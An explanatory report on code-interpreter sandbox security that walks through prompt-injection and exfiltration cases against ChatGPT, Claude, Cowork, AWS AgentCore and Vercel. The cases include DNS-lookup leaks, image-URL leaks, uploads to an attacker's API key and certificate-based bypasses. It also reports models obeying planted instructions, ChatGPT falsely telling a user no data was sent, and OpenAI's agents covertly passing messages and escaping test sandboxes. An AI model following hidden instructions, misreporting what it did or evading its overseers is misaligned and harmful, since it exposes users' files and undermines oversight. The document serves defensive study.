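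The victim saw a normal answer, and the only sign of the attack was a small label, "Talked to Gmail". medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT added the label only after reading the mailbox, so a user who noticed it could not have stopped anything. eSecurity Planet points to an OpenAI setting called "Always ask", which requires the user's approval before a connected app acts. It would have given the victim a chance to refuse, although people who approve such requests all day may not check each one closely.

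OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the package service involved, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point published. The press reports describe a demonstration and no theft from a real user. A planted instruction can still make ChatGPT read someone's mail, but the attacker now needs another way to get the text out.

### Why separate kernels did not prevent it

Check Point's attack did not require a sandbox escape. The attacker's code and the victim's code each stayed in its own sandbox and made ordinary network requests to a service that OpenAI meant them to use. gVisor would have handled those requests in the Sentry and a microVM in its guest kernel, and either would then have sent them on. A kernel can separate customers' memory, files and processes, but it can't detect that a note on a stored package contains someone's email.

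The network rules had the same gap. OpenAI blocked connections from one sandbox to another, but the two sandboxes instead took turns using a third machine that both could reach and write to.

The fix should therefore be made in the shared service. The simplest measure is to give sandboxes credentials that can only download packages. A service that has to accept data from sandboxes should store each account's data separately and check which account is making each request. Even a download-only service may leak a little information, because a package that another account recently requested could arrive faster than one the service has to fetch. This signal is slow and unreliable, and a much smaller risk than a service where sandboxes can store text.

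OpenAI had a similar failure in the sandboxes where it trains and tests its models. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by its own models in July 2026, an agent that needed a file it could not reach in May left a note for other agents in an Artifactory server. Others found the note and added to it until they had a message board. The agents used shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading software, so they did not have to exploit a vulnerability to write there. In early July OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work and restricted the requests that agents could send. Within days, agents were passing messages in folder names, which shows that blocking one place to write is a weak repair if the service has others.

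Check Point links the two cases more closely. According to medianet, Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that both began in the same shared service. OpenAI reports that its server was in the research environment and that the incident did not affect customer data or its products. Both accounts could be right if ChatGPT and the research environment ran separate copies of the same software, or if Check Point meant the same kind of service.

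### What a developer can choose

OpenAI chooses the unit of isolation for ChatGPT users, while developers who build on its API choose between two modes described in its documentation.

In automatic mode, OpenAI creates a container when the developer's software sends a request. If a container that ran code earlier in the conversation is still active, OpenAI reuses it instead. Code is therefore normally separated by conversation, and the developer doesn't have to keep track of anything.

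In explicit mode, the developer creates a container and includes its identifier in each request. Requests with the same identifier run in the same container, even if they belong to different conversations. This is useful when several conversations need the same large file, or when the developer wants to load data before the first question. It also means that the developer's software determines which conversations and users are kept separate, and OpenAI can't tell whether two requests come from one person or two.

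Automatic mode can also put different users in the same container, though less easily. Suppose a developer starts every new user's conversation from a copy of the same sample, which includes a code run. Each copy refers to that same run, so users who arrive while its container is active should all end up in that container. The developer can avoid this by leaving code runs out of the sample.

If an application confuses two customers, it can show one of them the other's files for as long as the provider keeps the sandbox. OpenAI's sandboxes expire after 20 minutes without use and cannot be revived, while Anthropic and Google Cloud can keep theirs for weeks. Longer retention lets a customer return to an analysis the next morning, but it also prolongs the risk of exposing files.

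### Two shops in one container

A company might offer small shops a bookkeeping assistant built on OpenAI's interface in explicit mode. The company's software might create one container when it starts and use that container's identifier for every customer.

At 10:00 a bakery uploads a spreadsheet with sales of $40,000 and gets a correct total. At 10:12 a florist uploads a spreadsheet with sales of $25,000 and also asks for a total. Only 12 minutes have passed, so the container is still active and holds the bakery's file. Customers may upload several spreadsheets, so the model reasonably writes code that adds up every spreadsheet in the folder, and the florist gets a total of $65,000 instead of $25,000.

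Neither customer has attacked anything. The florist might think the total is an arithmetic error, or might ask for a breakdown and see the bakery's sales line by line. A hostile customer could download the bakery's file or leave behind a program like Park's that alters every later customer's files.

The container would have expired at 10:20 if the bakery had been its last user. The florist's request moves the expiry to 10:32, and each later request moves it again. If the site never goes 20 minutes without a request, the container will last all day and hold every file that anyone uploads.

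OpenAI's isolation has worked as designed, since both requests came from one account and named the same container. The company has saved almost nothing by sharing a container, because separate ones for 200 customers would cost $6 at $0.03 a session. A single 64 GB container for everybody costs $1.92, the same as 64 separate 1 GB containers.

The fix is to create a container for each conversation and record on the company's own server which customer it belongs to. When a request arrives, the software should use the customer's login to find the container and not accept a container identifier from the browser, because a customer could replace it with someone else's.

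File downloads need the same check. The company fetches finished files from OpenAI with its own access key, which can open every container in its account, including those that automatic mode created. If the website sends visitors any file whose identifier they supply, one customer could obtain another's report even if the two customers' code never shared a sandbox. The identifiers are long and hard to guess, but they can turn up in logs, links and screenshots.

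Giving each conversation its own container still leaves customers to keep different clients' files out of the same conversation. If an accountant handles the bakery's and the florist's books in a single chat, both sets of files are in one sandbox, and hidden text in one client's spreadsheet could lead the model to change or copy the other's files. Starting a new conversation for each client avoids this if the application gives each conversation a new container.

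## Control of outgoing network traffic

Giving each conversation its own sandbox keeps other users' code away from a user's spreadsheet, but hidden text in the spreadsheet can still lead the model to write code that sends the data to an attacker. A stronger kernel boundary doesn't prevent this, because gVisor and Firecracker both pass on ordinary network traffic. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, argues that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle works for Vercel, which sells a sandbox with such controls, but researchers' 2026 attacks on other companies' sandboxes support the argument, since they got data out without breaking a kernel.

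### Four policies

| Policy | What the code can contact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside the sandbox | ChatGPT's first interpreter |
| Package servers only | Internal servers that supply public software | ChatGPT in January 2026 |
| Allowlist | Domains on a list | Claude's interpreter |
| Open access | Any public address | ChatGPT Work, or Vercel Sandbox with its default settings |

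With no network, the sales script can still add up a spreadsheet that the user has uploaded, but it can't fetch exchange rates or install a missing library. A package server lets the script install libraries, but it becomes part of the isolation boundary. ChatGPT accounts could pass messages to one another through such a server. In July 2026 OpenAI's models used flaws in another package server to escape a test sandbox, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026).

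An allowlist could let a script that works on a spreadsheet reach one currency service and nothing else. Its safety depends partly on what visitors can do on each listed site, since an attacker may be able to collect data there too. Open network access lets the code do whatever a programmer could do from an ordinary computer, including sending the spreadsheet anywhere.

The policy can also change during a session. Vercel's customers can install software with open access and then close the network before any untrusted code starts. The order matters because untrusted code could leave a program running in the background that uses any later opening. Tuttle suggests briefly allowing access to a destination for the finished output, which is safe only if the customer first ends leftover processes or trusts the destination not to pass data on.

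### How a filter identifies a destination

Suppose the sales script needs exchange rates from a site on the allowlist. Fetching them takes five steps.

1. The script looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address.
2. It opens a connection to that address.
3. It begins TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, by sending the site's name unencrypted. One machine often serves many sites and needs the name to choose the right certificate.
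4. The machine returns its certificate, a signed document that ties the site's name to an encryption key, and the script's software checks it.
5. The script sends its request in encrypted form. The request repeats the site's name and adds the page the script wants.

A filter can check the destination at several of these steps. Vercel's Malte Ubl, posting on X as cramforce, explained why Vercel rejected the simpler options. Filtering lookups is not enough, because code can connect to an address it already knows. Filtering addresses is too coarse, because one address can host many sites. A web proxy, which fetches pages for the code, doesn't handle other traffic such as database connections, and each program must be set up to use it. Vercel instead reads the name that the script sends in step 3.

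The code chooses that name, so it could give a permitted one while connecting to an attacker's machine. The filter therefore has to make sure that the machine serves the named site. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, traffic flows only to machines that do.

The code could also use domain fronting, which means giving a permitted name in step 3 and a different one inside the encrypted request in step 5. If the same hosting company serves both sites, it may deliver the request to the second site. Many hosting companies reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't stop them by default.

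To check step 5, the filter has to decrypt the traffic. The provider creates a certificate authority and sets up the sandbox to trust it, so the filter can pose as the website, read the request, and encrypt it again before sending it on. Vercel does this only for domains with special rules, and the network company Cloudflare (2026) does it for encrypted web traffic from its own sandboxes. Both create a separate authority for each sandbox. The filter can also add a password to the outgoing request, which keeps the password hidden from the code. The main drawback is that programs with their own list of trusted authorities will refuse the connection until someone adds the new authority to that list.

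Vercel runs its firewall on the host, where code with root inside the sandbox can't switch it off. Small errors can still defeat a filter, as two flaws in Anthropic's tools for running code on developers' own computers showed. One tool failed to enforce its network restrictions when the user had listed no permitted domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the filter and the software that made the connection could read a specially written name differently, so the filter approved one site while the software contacted another, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

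### Why a name lookup is a message

When a program looks up a domain name, its request goes first to a resolver, a server that the provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it passes the request on until it reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. Anyone can buy a domain and run that server.

The code chooses which domain name to look up, and the domain's owner sees that name. If the sales script looks up a name that begins with "sales-40000" under an attacker's domain, the attacker learns the bakery's total. This works even if the lookup fails and the script never connects to anything. The attacker can also send instructions back to the sandbox in the answer to the lookup.

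A firewall that blocks every direct connection from the sandbox doesn't stop code from sending data out through DNS queries, because the sandbox contacts only the provider's resolver, and the resolver can reach the internet.

The channel is slow. In a demonstration by the security company BeyondTrust (2026), each lookup carried at most 60 characters of encoded text, or about 45 bytes of data. At that rate, a 1 MB spreadsheet would take about 22,000 lookups, which a provider could easily notice. But a model can summarise the spreadsheet first, and ten lookups could carry 450 bytes, enough for a customer's name and the most important figures. Limiting the number of lookups therefore protects large files better than short secrets.

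A provider can turn off DNS in the sandbox or have the resolver answer only for permitted names. Vercel's closed mode blocks DNS, and its domain allowlists filter lookups as well as connections. However, a customer who allows only a range of IP addresses leaves DNS completely open, even if all those addresses are private. Another option is a web proxy, which looks up outside names itself so the sandbox doesn't need to.

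### ChatGPT from 2023 to 2026

During early testing, Willison wrote in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* that ChatGPT's first interpreter could not make web requests or download packages. Users got around the download limit by uploading packages themselves. In July 2024, Willison noted in *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”* that the developer Nico Ritschel had built a GPT that fetched packages through an outside service and had ChatGPT place them in the sandbox. The sandbox was still offline, but the assistant could bring files into it.

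At the end of 2024, ChatGPT had two ways to run Python. Code Interpreter could read uploaded files but not contact the internet. Python in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, ran in the user's browser through Pyodide and could contact websites but not read uploaded files, according to Willison. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, neither tool could both read uploaded files and contact the internet.

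By January 2026 the sandbox could install packages through OpenAI's internal servers. ChatGPT also had a separate tool that downloaded files from the web into the sandbox, but only from addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Without this rule, a planted instruction could have led ChatGPT to leak part of the user's spreadsheet by writing it into a web address and requesting that address. Willison tried to make the tool fetch such an address and failed. ChatGPT's browsing tool did accept a short made-up address, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier messages.

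OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, on 9 July 2026. By 27 July, Simon Willison had found that its sandbox could reach the internet. He tested it in more detail in August, and it appeared to allow connections to every domain by default, according to The AI Wire's summary, *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026). Claude's interpreter, by contrast, has been able to reach only a short list of domains since it gained internet access in September 2025.

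In the same test, on 30 August, ordinary chats blocked both outside connections and package installation. Willison had been able to install packages in January, but that ability seemed to be gone. The change may be connected to OpenAI shutting down the package service that Check Point had used to move data between accounts, though OpenAI has not linked the two. At the time of the test, code in an ordinary chat therefore had about as little network access as in 2023, while code in Work had far more.

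According to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Work's sandbox is an isolated microVM, which should protect OpenAI's host and other customers well. The user's own files are more exposed. The AI Wire reports that a file saved in one of a user's Work sessions is immediately visible in another. An instruction planted in one task could therefore lead code to find a document from an unrelated task and send it out over an open connection. Willison wrote that OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against this kind of attack. Free accounts are not exposed because Work is available only to customers who pay at least $20 a month.

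### The allowlist for developers

OpenAI's *Containers* reference lists two network policies for the containers developers rent, "disabled" and "allowlist", the second of which comes with a list of permitted domains. There is no setting for open access. The list names only domains, so a developer can't use it to permit one page on a site or to let code read from a site without sending to it.

OpenAI advised users of Codex, its programming agent, to allow only the necessary domains and methods, according to Willison. A method is the type of web request, such as fetching a page or submitting data. Blocking submissions helps, but code can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it fetches.

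*Responses API Outage* (2026), a repost from OpenAI's forum, describes a developer's tests during an outage in April 2026. In the tests, containers with an allowlist tried to send traffic through a proxy. Programs that bypassed the proxy could not look up outside domain names, and neither could programs in containers with the network disabled. Blocking these lookups would be the safer design, but the developer ran the tests while the service was failing and could see only what a program inside the container saw.

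### Lookups that left ChatGPT's sandbox

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes how data could leave ChatGPT's interpreter through DNS. The interpreter was supposed to be closed to outgoing traffic, and direct connections failed, but DNS lookups still reached outside servers. The researchers could send data out in the domain names they looked up and receive instructions in the answers, which let them run commands in the sandbox from their own server. The commands and their results never appeared in the chat, so the model could not refuse them. The attack did not reach OpenAI's host.

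The victim had to paste a malicious prompt into a chat or open a custom GPT that contained it. The prompt might be advertised as a way to unlock paid features. In one demonstration, a GPT was presented as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the GPT gave an ordinary assessment while the researchers' server received it along with the patient's name. Over such a slow channel, the model's conclusions are easier to steal than the whole file, and they may be more useful to the attacker.

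When a GPT calls an outside service through ChatGPT's official feature, the user sees the destination and the data and can refuse. No such prompt appeared here, because code running in the sandbox sent the data through DNS lookups. According to Check Point, the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so it did not flag the lookups as a transfer to resist or to raise with the user. The code for a DNS lookup also contains nothing that obviously submits a file.

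When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not. Its denial was not evidence, because a model has access to the code it writes and the output it gets back, but not to the traffic on the provider's network. The false assumption that allowed the attack probably also led to this answer.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its report. The report describes demonstrations but no thefts from real users.

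It is unclear how long the DNS channel had been open. In June 2024 Incoherency reported that DNS did not work in ChatGPT's sandbox. If so, OpenAI must have enabled it later, possibly so that the sandbox could find the internal package servers by name. But the test ran inside the sandbox, and a failed lookup there doesn't prove that no query got out.

### Amazon's sandbox mode

BeyondTrust tested Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which companies use to run code written by their AI agents. A test program inside the sandbox seemed to fail to connect, but its DNS lookup reached an outside server that the researchers were monitoring. The interpreter runs in Firecracker microVMs, and BeyondTrust praised the isolation they provide.

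AgentCore offers three network modes. Public mode leaves outgoing traffic open. Sandbox mode was supposed to reach only Amazon's S3 file storage, and AWS's documentation originally described it as an "isolated environment with no external access". VPC mode puts the interpreter in a private network that the customer configures.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. The new wording was "limited external network access". AWS rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, including a statement from AWS that its services were "operating as expected" and that sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3.

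AWS was right that a program normally has to look up S3's address before using it, but a resolver can allow that without forwarding queries for every other name. AWS closed the channel after all on 15 April. By then, Unit 42 had published a second report of the same weakness, *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026).

The damage depended on what the customer allowed the interpreter to do. Code in AgentCore can act with the permissions of an AWS role, an identity that gives access to other services. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account, so an instruction planted in one spreadsheet could have exposed far more than that spreadsheet. A role with fewer permissions would have limited the loss even while DNS was open.

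AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. But Gębala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, found on 26 April that VPC mode still let DNS lookups out unless the customer added a separate DNS firewall. Customers who followed AWS's advice without adding the firewall were therefore worse protected against this attack than those who stayed in sandbox mode.

### A certificate that made an approved server call out

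Vercel's firewall filters lookups, but researchers at the security startup AIR found another way to get data past its allowlist. Smalley (2026) reported the finding in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, published on 13 October by the news site The Record. Code in the sandbox sent a specially made certificate to a server on the allowlist. While handling the certificate, that server sent the data to the attackers' server in a request.

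In an ordinary web connection only the server presents a certificate, but TLS also lets the connecting program present one. A certificate can contain web addresses where the recipient can find more information, such as who issued it. AIR's certificate presumably used this feature. The sandbox contacted only an approved server, so the firewall had nothing to block.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, called the leak very hard to patch and told The Record that Vercel needed time because the fix was unclear. Vercel did not immediately respond to The Record's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

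Whether an attack works depends on which servers a customer has approved and how those servers handle certificates. A server that ignores certificates from visitors, or never follows the addresses in them, would not pass anything on. Vercel's closed mode should also be safe because it has no approved server to misuse. Otherwise, decrypting the connection at the firewall would probably help, because the sandbox's certificate would go no further. This would work only if the firewall doesn't follow the addresses in the certificate either.

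AIR believes the flaw had existed for a long time. If so, it was probably there in August, when Vercel offered up to $1 million over two weeks for ways to break out of its sandbox. Firerun reports that the challenge covered the firewall as well as the microVM. Such contests are useful, but a lack of reported bypasses would not have shown that the allowlist was secure.

### What "no internet access" has to cover

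Cutting a sandbox off from the internet takes more than blocking direct connections. The provider also has to stop DNS lookups for outside names, including those that seem to fail, and check every internal server the sandbox can reach, because a package server or resolver may forward a request or store text that someone else can read. Tools that fetch files for the code need the same scrutiny, since a tool that accepts any address the model writes is in effect an internet connection. The host's own connection also matters if the sandbox's other boundaries fail, as they did in the Copilot escape.

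Providers should test these controls by trying to send a harmless marker out of the sandbox by each route and watching for it on an outside server. An error message inside the sandbox does not prove that the data was blocked, as BeyondTrust's test showed. Providers should repeat the test whenever they add a feature, because a new package service or download tool can open a new route.

Customers need to know what a provider means by a closed network. Vercel states that its closed mode blocks DNS, which is more useful than AWS's original promise of "no external access". Providers need to claim less for an allowlist, because it limits which servers the code can contact directly but not what those servers do with the data.

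## Prompt injection that makes an interpreter send out uploaded files

An attacker who wants a user's spreadsheet doesn't have to escape from a sandbox, because prompt injection can make the model collect the file and send it. The argument has four premises:

1. The sandbox holds private files.
2. The model also reads text that an attacker wrote.
3. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
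4. Some channel leads from the model or its sandbox to the attacker.

If all four are true, an attacker can steal the files while every isolation boundary holds.

Suppose the bakery's owner uploads a year of sales figures and a supplier's price list, and asks which ingredients have become too expensive. The price list contains a hidden instruction to send the sales figures elsewhere. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and writes a few lines of Python to carry it out, which the sandbox runs like any other code. The code is allowed to open the file and contact the destination, so neither gVisor nor a microVM stops it.

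This shows that theft is possible, not how often it would succeed. That depends on how well each premise fits a particular product.

### Objections to the premises

Users can limit the loss by keeping sensitive data out of the sandbox, and deleting a column of customers' names before uploading a file is a sensible precaution. Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude* similarly notes that Claude can leak only what it can reach through the user's prompt, project or connected services. But people use hosted interpreters to analyse files that matter to them, and the model can bring in data they didn't upload. Claude can search a user's earlier chats, for example, and a connected mailbox may hold far more than any upload.

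A user who analyses only figures they typed themselves gives an attacker no way to inject instructions, but few people work that way for long. A sales file may include comments that customers typed into an order form, and price lists come from suppliers. Even trusted connections can carry an attack. Anthropic's engineers point out that a vetted link to GitHub can still deliver a project description that an attacker has tampered with. Reading a file before uploading it may not help either. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a January 2026 report by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack with instructions hidden in a Word document where a reader would almost certainly miss them.

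The best models now resist most planted instructions. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. But an attacker can easily send the same document to many people. At a 0.1% success rate, a document that 10,000 people give to their assistants would still produce about ten victims. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, argues that 99% is "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Results also vary by product and attack. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher's web page made Claude Code run the researcher's code in up to 80% of attempts.

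The provider has more control over the channel to the attacker than over the other parts of the attack. Anthropic's help page says that turning off network access stops data from leaving the sandbox. This is true if the setting blocks all traffic, but ChatGPT's closed sandbox still leaked data through DNS lookups. The model can also send data out without using the sandbox's network. Anthropic's page warns that connected services remain open whatever the network setting.

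In May 2026 Willison described another way to leak files, through Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened the email, an image in it could send an attacker's server a link for downloading one of the user's files.

Users could also watch for suspicious behaviour, as Anthropic recommends on the same help page. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Watching is a weak protection for people who use an interpreter for spreadsheets, because they are even less likely than Claude Code users to recognise a harmful line of Python.

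### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) gave a shorter version of the same argument in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published in June. The trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison treats the inability to separate instructions from data as a property of all current models that nobody knows how to remove completely, so it isn't one of the three, and the practical advice is to remove one of the abilities that are.

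Willison considers outside communication the easiest to remove. Past fixes support this. The 2025 essay lists 17 products and features in which researchers had shown this kind of theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In almost every case the company fixed the problem by blocking the route used to send the data out.

A user can also create the trifecta by connecting tools from different companies, each harmless by itself, such as one that reads email, one that reads web pages and one that posts messages. Willison also described a GitHub tool that had all three abilities. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

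Breaking the trifecta prevents data theft but not every kind of harm. Even if a sandbox can't send data out, a planted instruction can still change the sales figures or, as Park showed in ChatGPT, leave a program running that alters files uploaded later.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and hostile users

Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. In both cases, software joins trusted and untrusted text. People now use the term for several situations with different victims.

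| Situation | Who wrote the harmful text | How it reaches the model | Who can lose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | An outsider | In a file, web page or program's output | The user |
| Direct injection through a deceived user | An outsider | The user pastes it into the chat | The user |
| Hostile user | The user | The user types it | The provider, or other customers if a boundary fails |

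Figueroa's exploration of ChatGPT's sandbox belongs in the last row, although its title calls it prompt injection. Researchers also often use "direct prompt injection" for cases where people trick a model themselves. Willison prefers to call this jailbreaking, and warns that developers who confuse it with prompt injection may ignore a threat to their customers. A company can more easily tolerate a user who makes its assistant say something embarrassing than an outsider who reads its customers' files.

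Direct injection through a deceived user is especially hard for a model to recognise. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt also told Claude to send the employee's cloud access keys to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's defenses in the model look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but in this case the user appeared to want what the instructions asked for. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer, but a user can paste a stranger's prompt into a hosted interpreter just as easily, and some versions of Check Point's attacks on ChatGPT relied on users doing so.

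### ChatGPT and the weather page, 2023

Johann Rehberger, who also discovered that GPTs shared a sandbox, warned on 10 November 2023 that a web page could make ChatGPT encode uploaded files as text and send them to another site, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new code interpreting tool could become a hacker's paradise*.

Avram Piltch of the technology site Tom's Hardware then tested this by uploading a text file containing a made-up password and access key, and building a working weather forecast page that also held instructions for ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Python code writer has a major security hole* reported that after Piltch gave it the page's address, ChatGPT read the file, turned its contents into one long line suitable for a web address, and sent them to Piltch's server.

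The victim had to upload a sensitive file and paste the attacker's web address into the chat. TechRadar stressed that the attack could expose only the files of the person who pasted the address, so an attacker had to persuade each victim or take over a website that people already trusted. This limited the attack, but asking an assistant to summarise a web page is an ordinary request. ChatGPT also gave each user a single sandbox at the time, so a file from an earlier chat may have been at risk too.

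The sandbox had no internet connection in 2023, so the data probably left through the chat window. Rehberger had reported a way to do this to OpenAI in early April. If a chat displays an image from the web, the user's browser requests it from the image's address. An attacker who can make the model write that address can have it include stolen text, which the browser then sends without the user clicking anything. The interpreter increased the risk to uploaded files because code could read a whole file and encode it without mistakes.

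OpenAI made its first repair in December 2023, about eight months after Rehberger's report. ChatGPT's website began to check with an OpenAI service whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine still worked, so an attacker could leak some text one character at a time. The iPhone app didn't have the check yet.

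In December 2024, the security company Tenable (2025) told OpenAI about a way around the check, and OpenAI still hadn't fixed it when Tenable published its findings. Willison's tests showed that by January 2026 ChatGPT's web tools had stricter limits on addresses that the model made up.

Such limits can also have gaps. Claude's tool for opening web pages would not open addresses that the model had composed, but it followed links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited this gap. Paul's website offered Claude a series of links, one for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing among them. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem, and it paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it had opened.

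### Anthropic's own interface on Claude's allowlist

In October 2025 Rehberger found a much faster way to get data out of Claude's hosted interpreter. Its default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's programming interface (API), which developers use to add Claude to their software. Part of it, the Files API, stores files in a developer's account. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the account.

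Rehberger put instructions and an API key into a document. When the victim asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude followed the instructions. It looked up the victim's most recent conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox and uploaded the file using the key, so the file appeared in Rehberger's account. Rehberger used a past conversation to show how far the attack could reach, but an uploaded spreadsheet would have been easier to take because it would already be in the sandbox.

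According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, each upload could be up to 30 MB, and an attacker could send several. Claude refused many attempts before Rehberger found a version that worked reliably. The attack was not certain to succeed, but one success could send out every file in the sandbox.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October through HackerOne, a service that handles bug reports for companies. An hour later the report was closed as out of scope because it was considered a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that the report had been closed because of a process error.

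The correction was right, because the flaw was in a network rule that Anthropic controlled. A more cautious model would have made the flaw harder to exploit but would not have fixed it. Anthropic had already warned users that planted instructions could make Claude leak data, but a customer who chose "Package managers only" could reasonably expect the setting to let Claude download software and do little else.

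### An allowed domain is not an allowed account

Claude's network filter worked as designed, because the file did go to Anthropic. A filter that checks only a site's name can identify which company receives the data but not which customer account, because the API key that determines the account is inside the encrypted request. Allowlisting any service with customer accounts therefore lets code send data to any account there, including an attacker's.

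Many popular services have this weakness. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and GitHub as examples. Anyone can open an account on either and publish files. Anthropic's help page includes both in its examples of package sources for the default setting, and Rehberger suspected that other domains on Claude's list would allow similar attacks. A wildcard entry, which permits every address under a cloud company's domain, is even riskier, because an attacker can rent space under the same domain.

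Willison has collected similar failures in other products.

| Product | Destination that it allowed | Why an attacker could collect data there |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain that Salesforce had let expire | The researchers registered it themselves |
| Google Antigravity, a programming tool, November 2025 | A site for inspecting web requests | Anyone can create a page there and see what arrives |
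| Superhuman, an email program, January 2026 | Google's site for documents | The same site hosts forms, which can store whatever a request contains |

The Salesforce and Superhuman rules controlled which images the products could display. They were not sandbox firewalls, but they failed for the same reason. In each case, a developer had approved a domain name, and the attacker needed only a place to collect data at that domain.

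Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the signed-in user's own Anthropic account. To do that, the filter must decrypt the traffic and read the key in each request. If the interpreter doesn't need Anthropic's API, removing it from the allowlist would be simpler.

### The same route in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, in January 2026. Cowork is not a hosted interpreter, because it runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It can work in a folder the user selects, and it also allowed connections to Anthropic's API. Two days after the release, PromptArmor showed that Rehberger's attack worked on Cowork too. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the original flaw but had not fixed it.

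In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file that appeared to contain useful instructions for analysing them. Hidden text in that file made Claude send a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account. Cowork didn't request approval at any point. The attacker could then ask Claude about the stolen document.

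The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injection better, to send out customer records. PromptArmor didn't publish success rates for either model, so the tests show that the stronger model was also vulnerable, but not how much safer it was.

Anthropic first responded by preparing updates to Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's engineers described the finished fix in May. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, a temporary code issued to that virtual machine. It rejects requests that use an attacker's key and blocks request settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something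 from elsewhere. The engineers put the proxy on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers.

Anthropic's engineers now regard an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", permission to use every function the domain offers. They also note that gVisor and the virtual machine software were dependable, while Anthropic's own proxy failed.

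This closed the route in Cowork, but the engineers don't mention a similar change to the hosted interpreter in Claude's chat, where Rehberger first found the flaw. InfoQ's July summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), also describes a fix only for Cowork. Anthropic may have fixed the chat product without announcing it, and a change should be easier there because the sandbox runs on Anthropic's own servers, but customers can't confirm a fix from these accounts.

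The default settings therefore still matter. In May 2026 Anthropic's help page listed network access as on for Free, Pro and Max customers, and off for new Enterprise customers. For Team customers, it listed access as on in one place and off in another. An administrator who wants network access off should check the setting rather than rely on the default.

### The CIBER benchmark

These cases don't show how often such attacks succeed. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) measured success rates for attacks on code interpreters with 57,000 automated tests. The tests used 25 risky tasks from an earlier collection called RedCode, including reading sensitive files, deleting files and writing code with weak encryption. Each test ran in a Docker container, and a program then checked whether the harmful action had taken effect. This is more reliable than reading the model's answer, because a model can write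 a refusal and still run the code.

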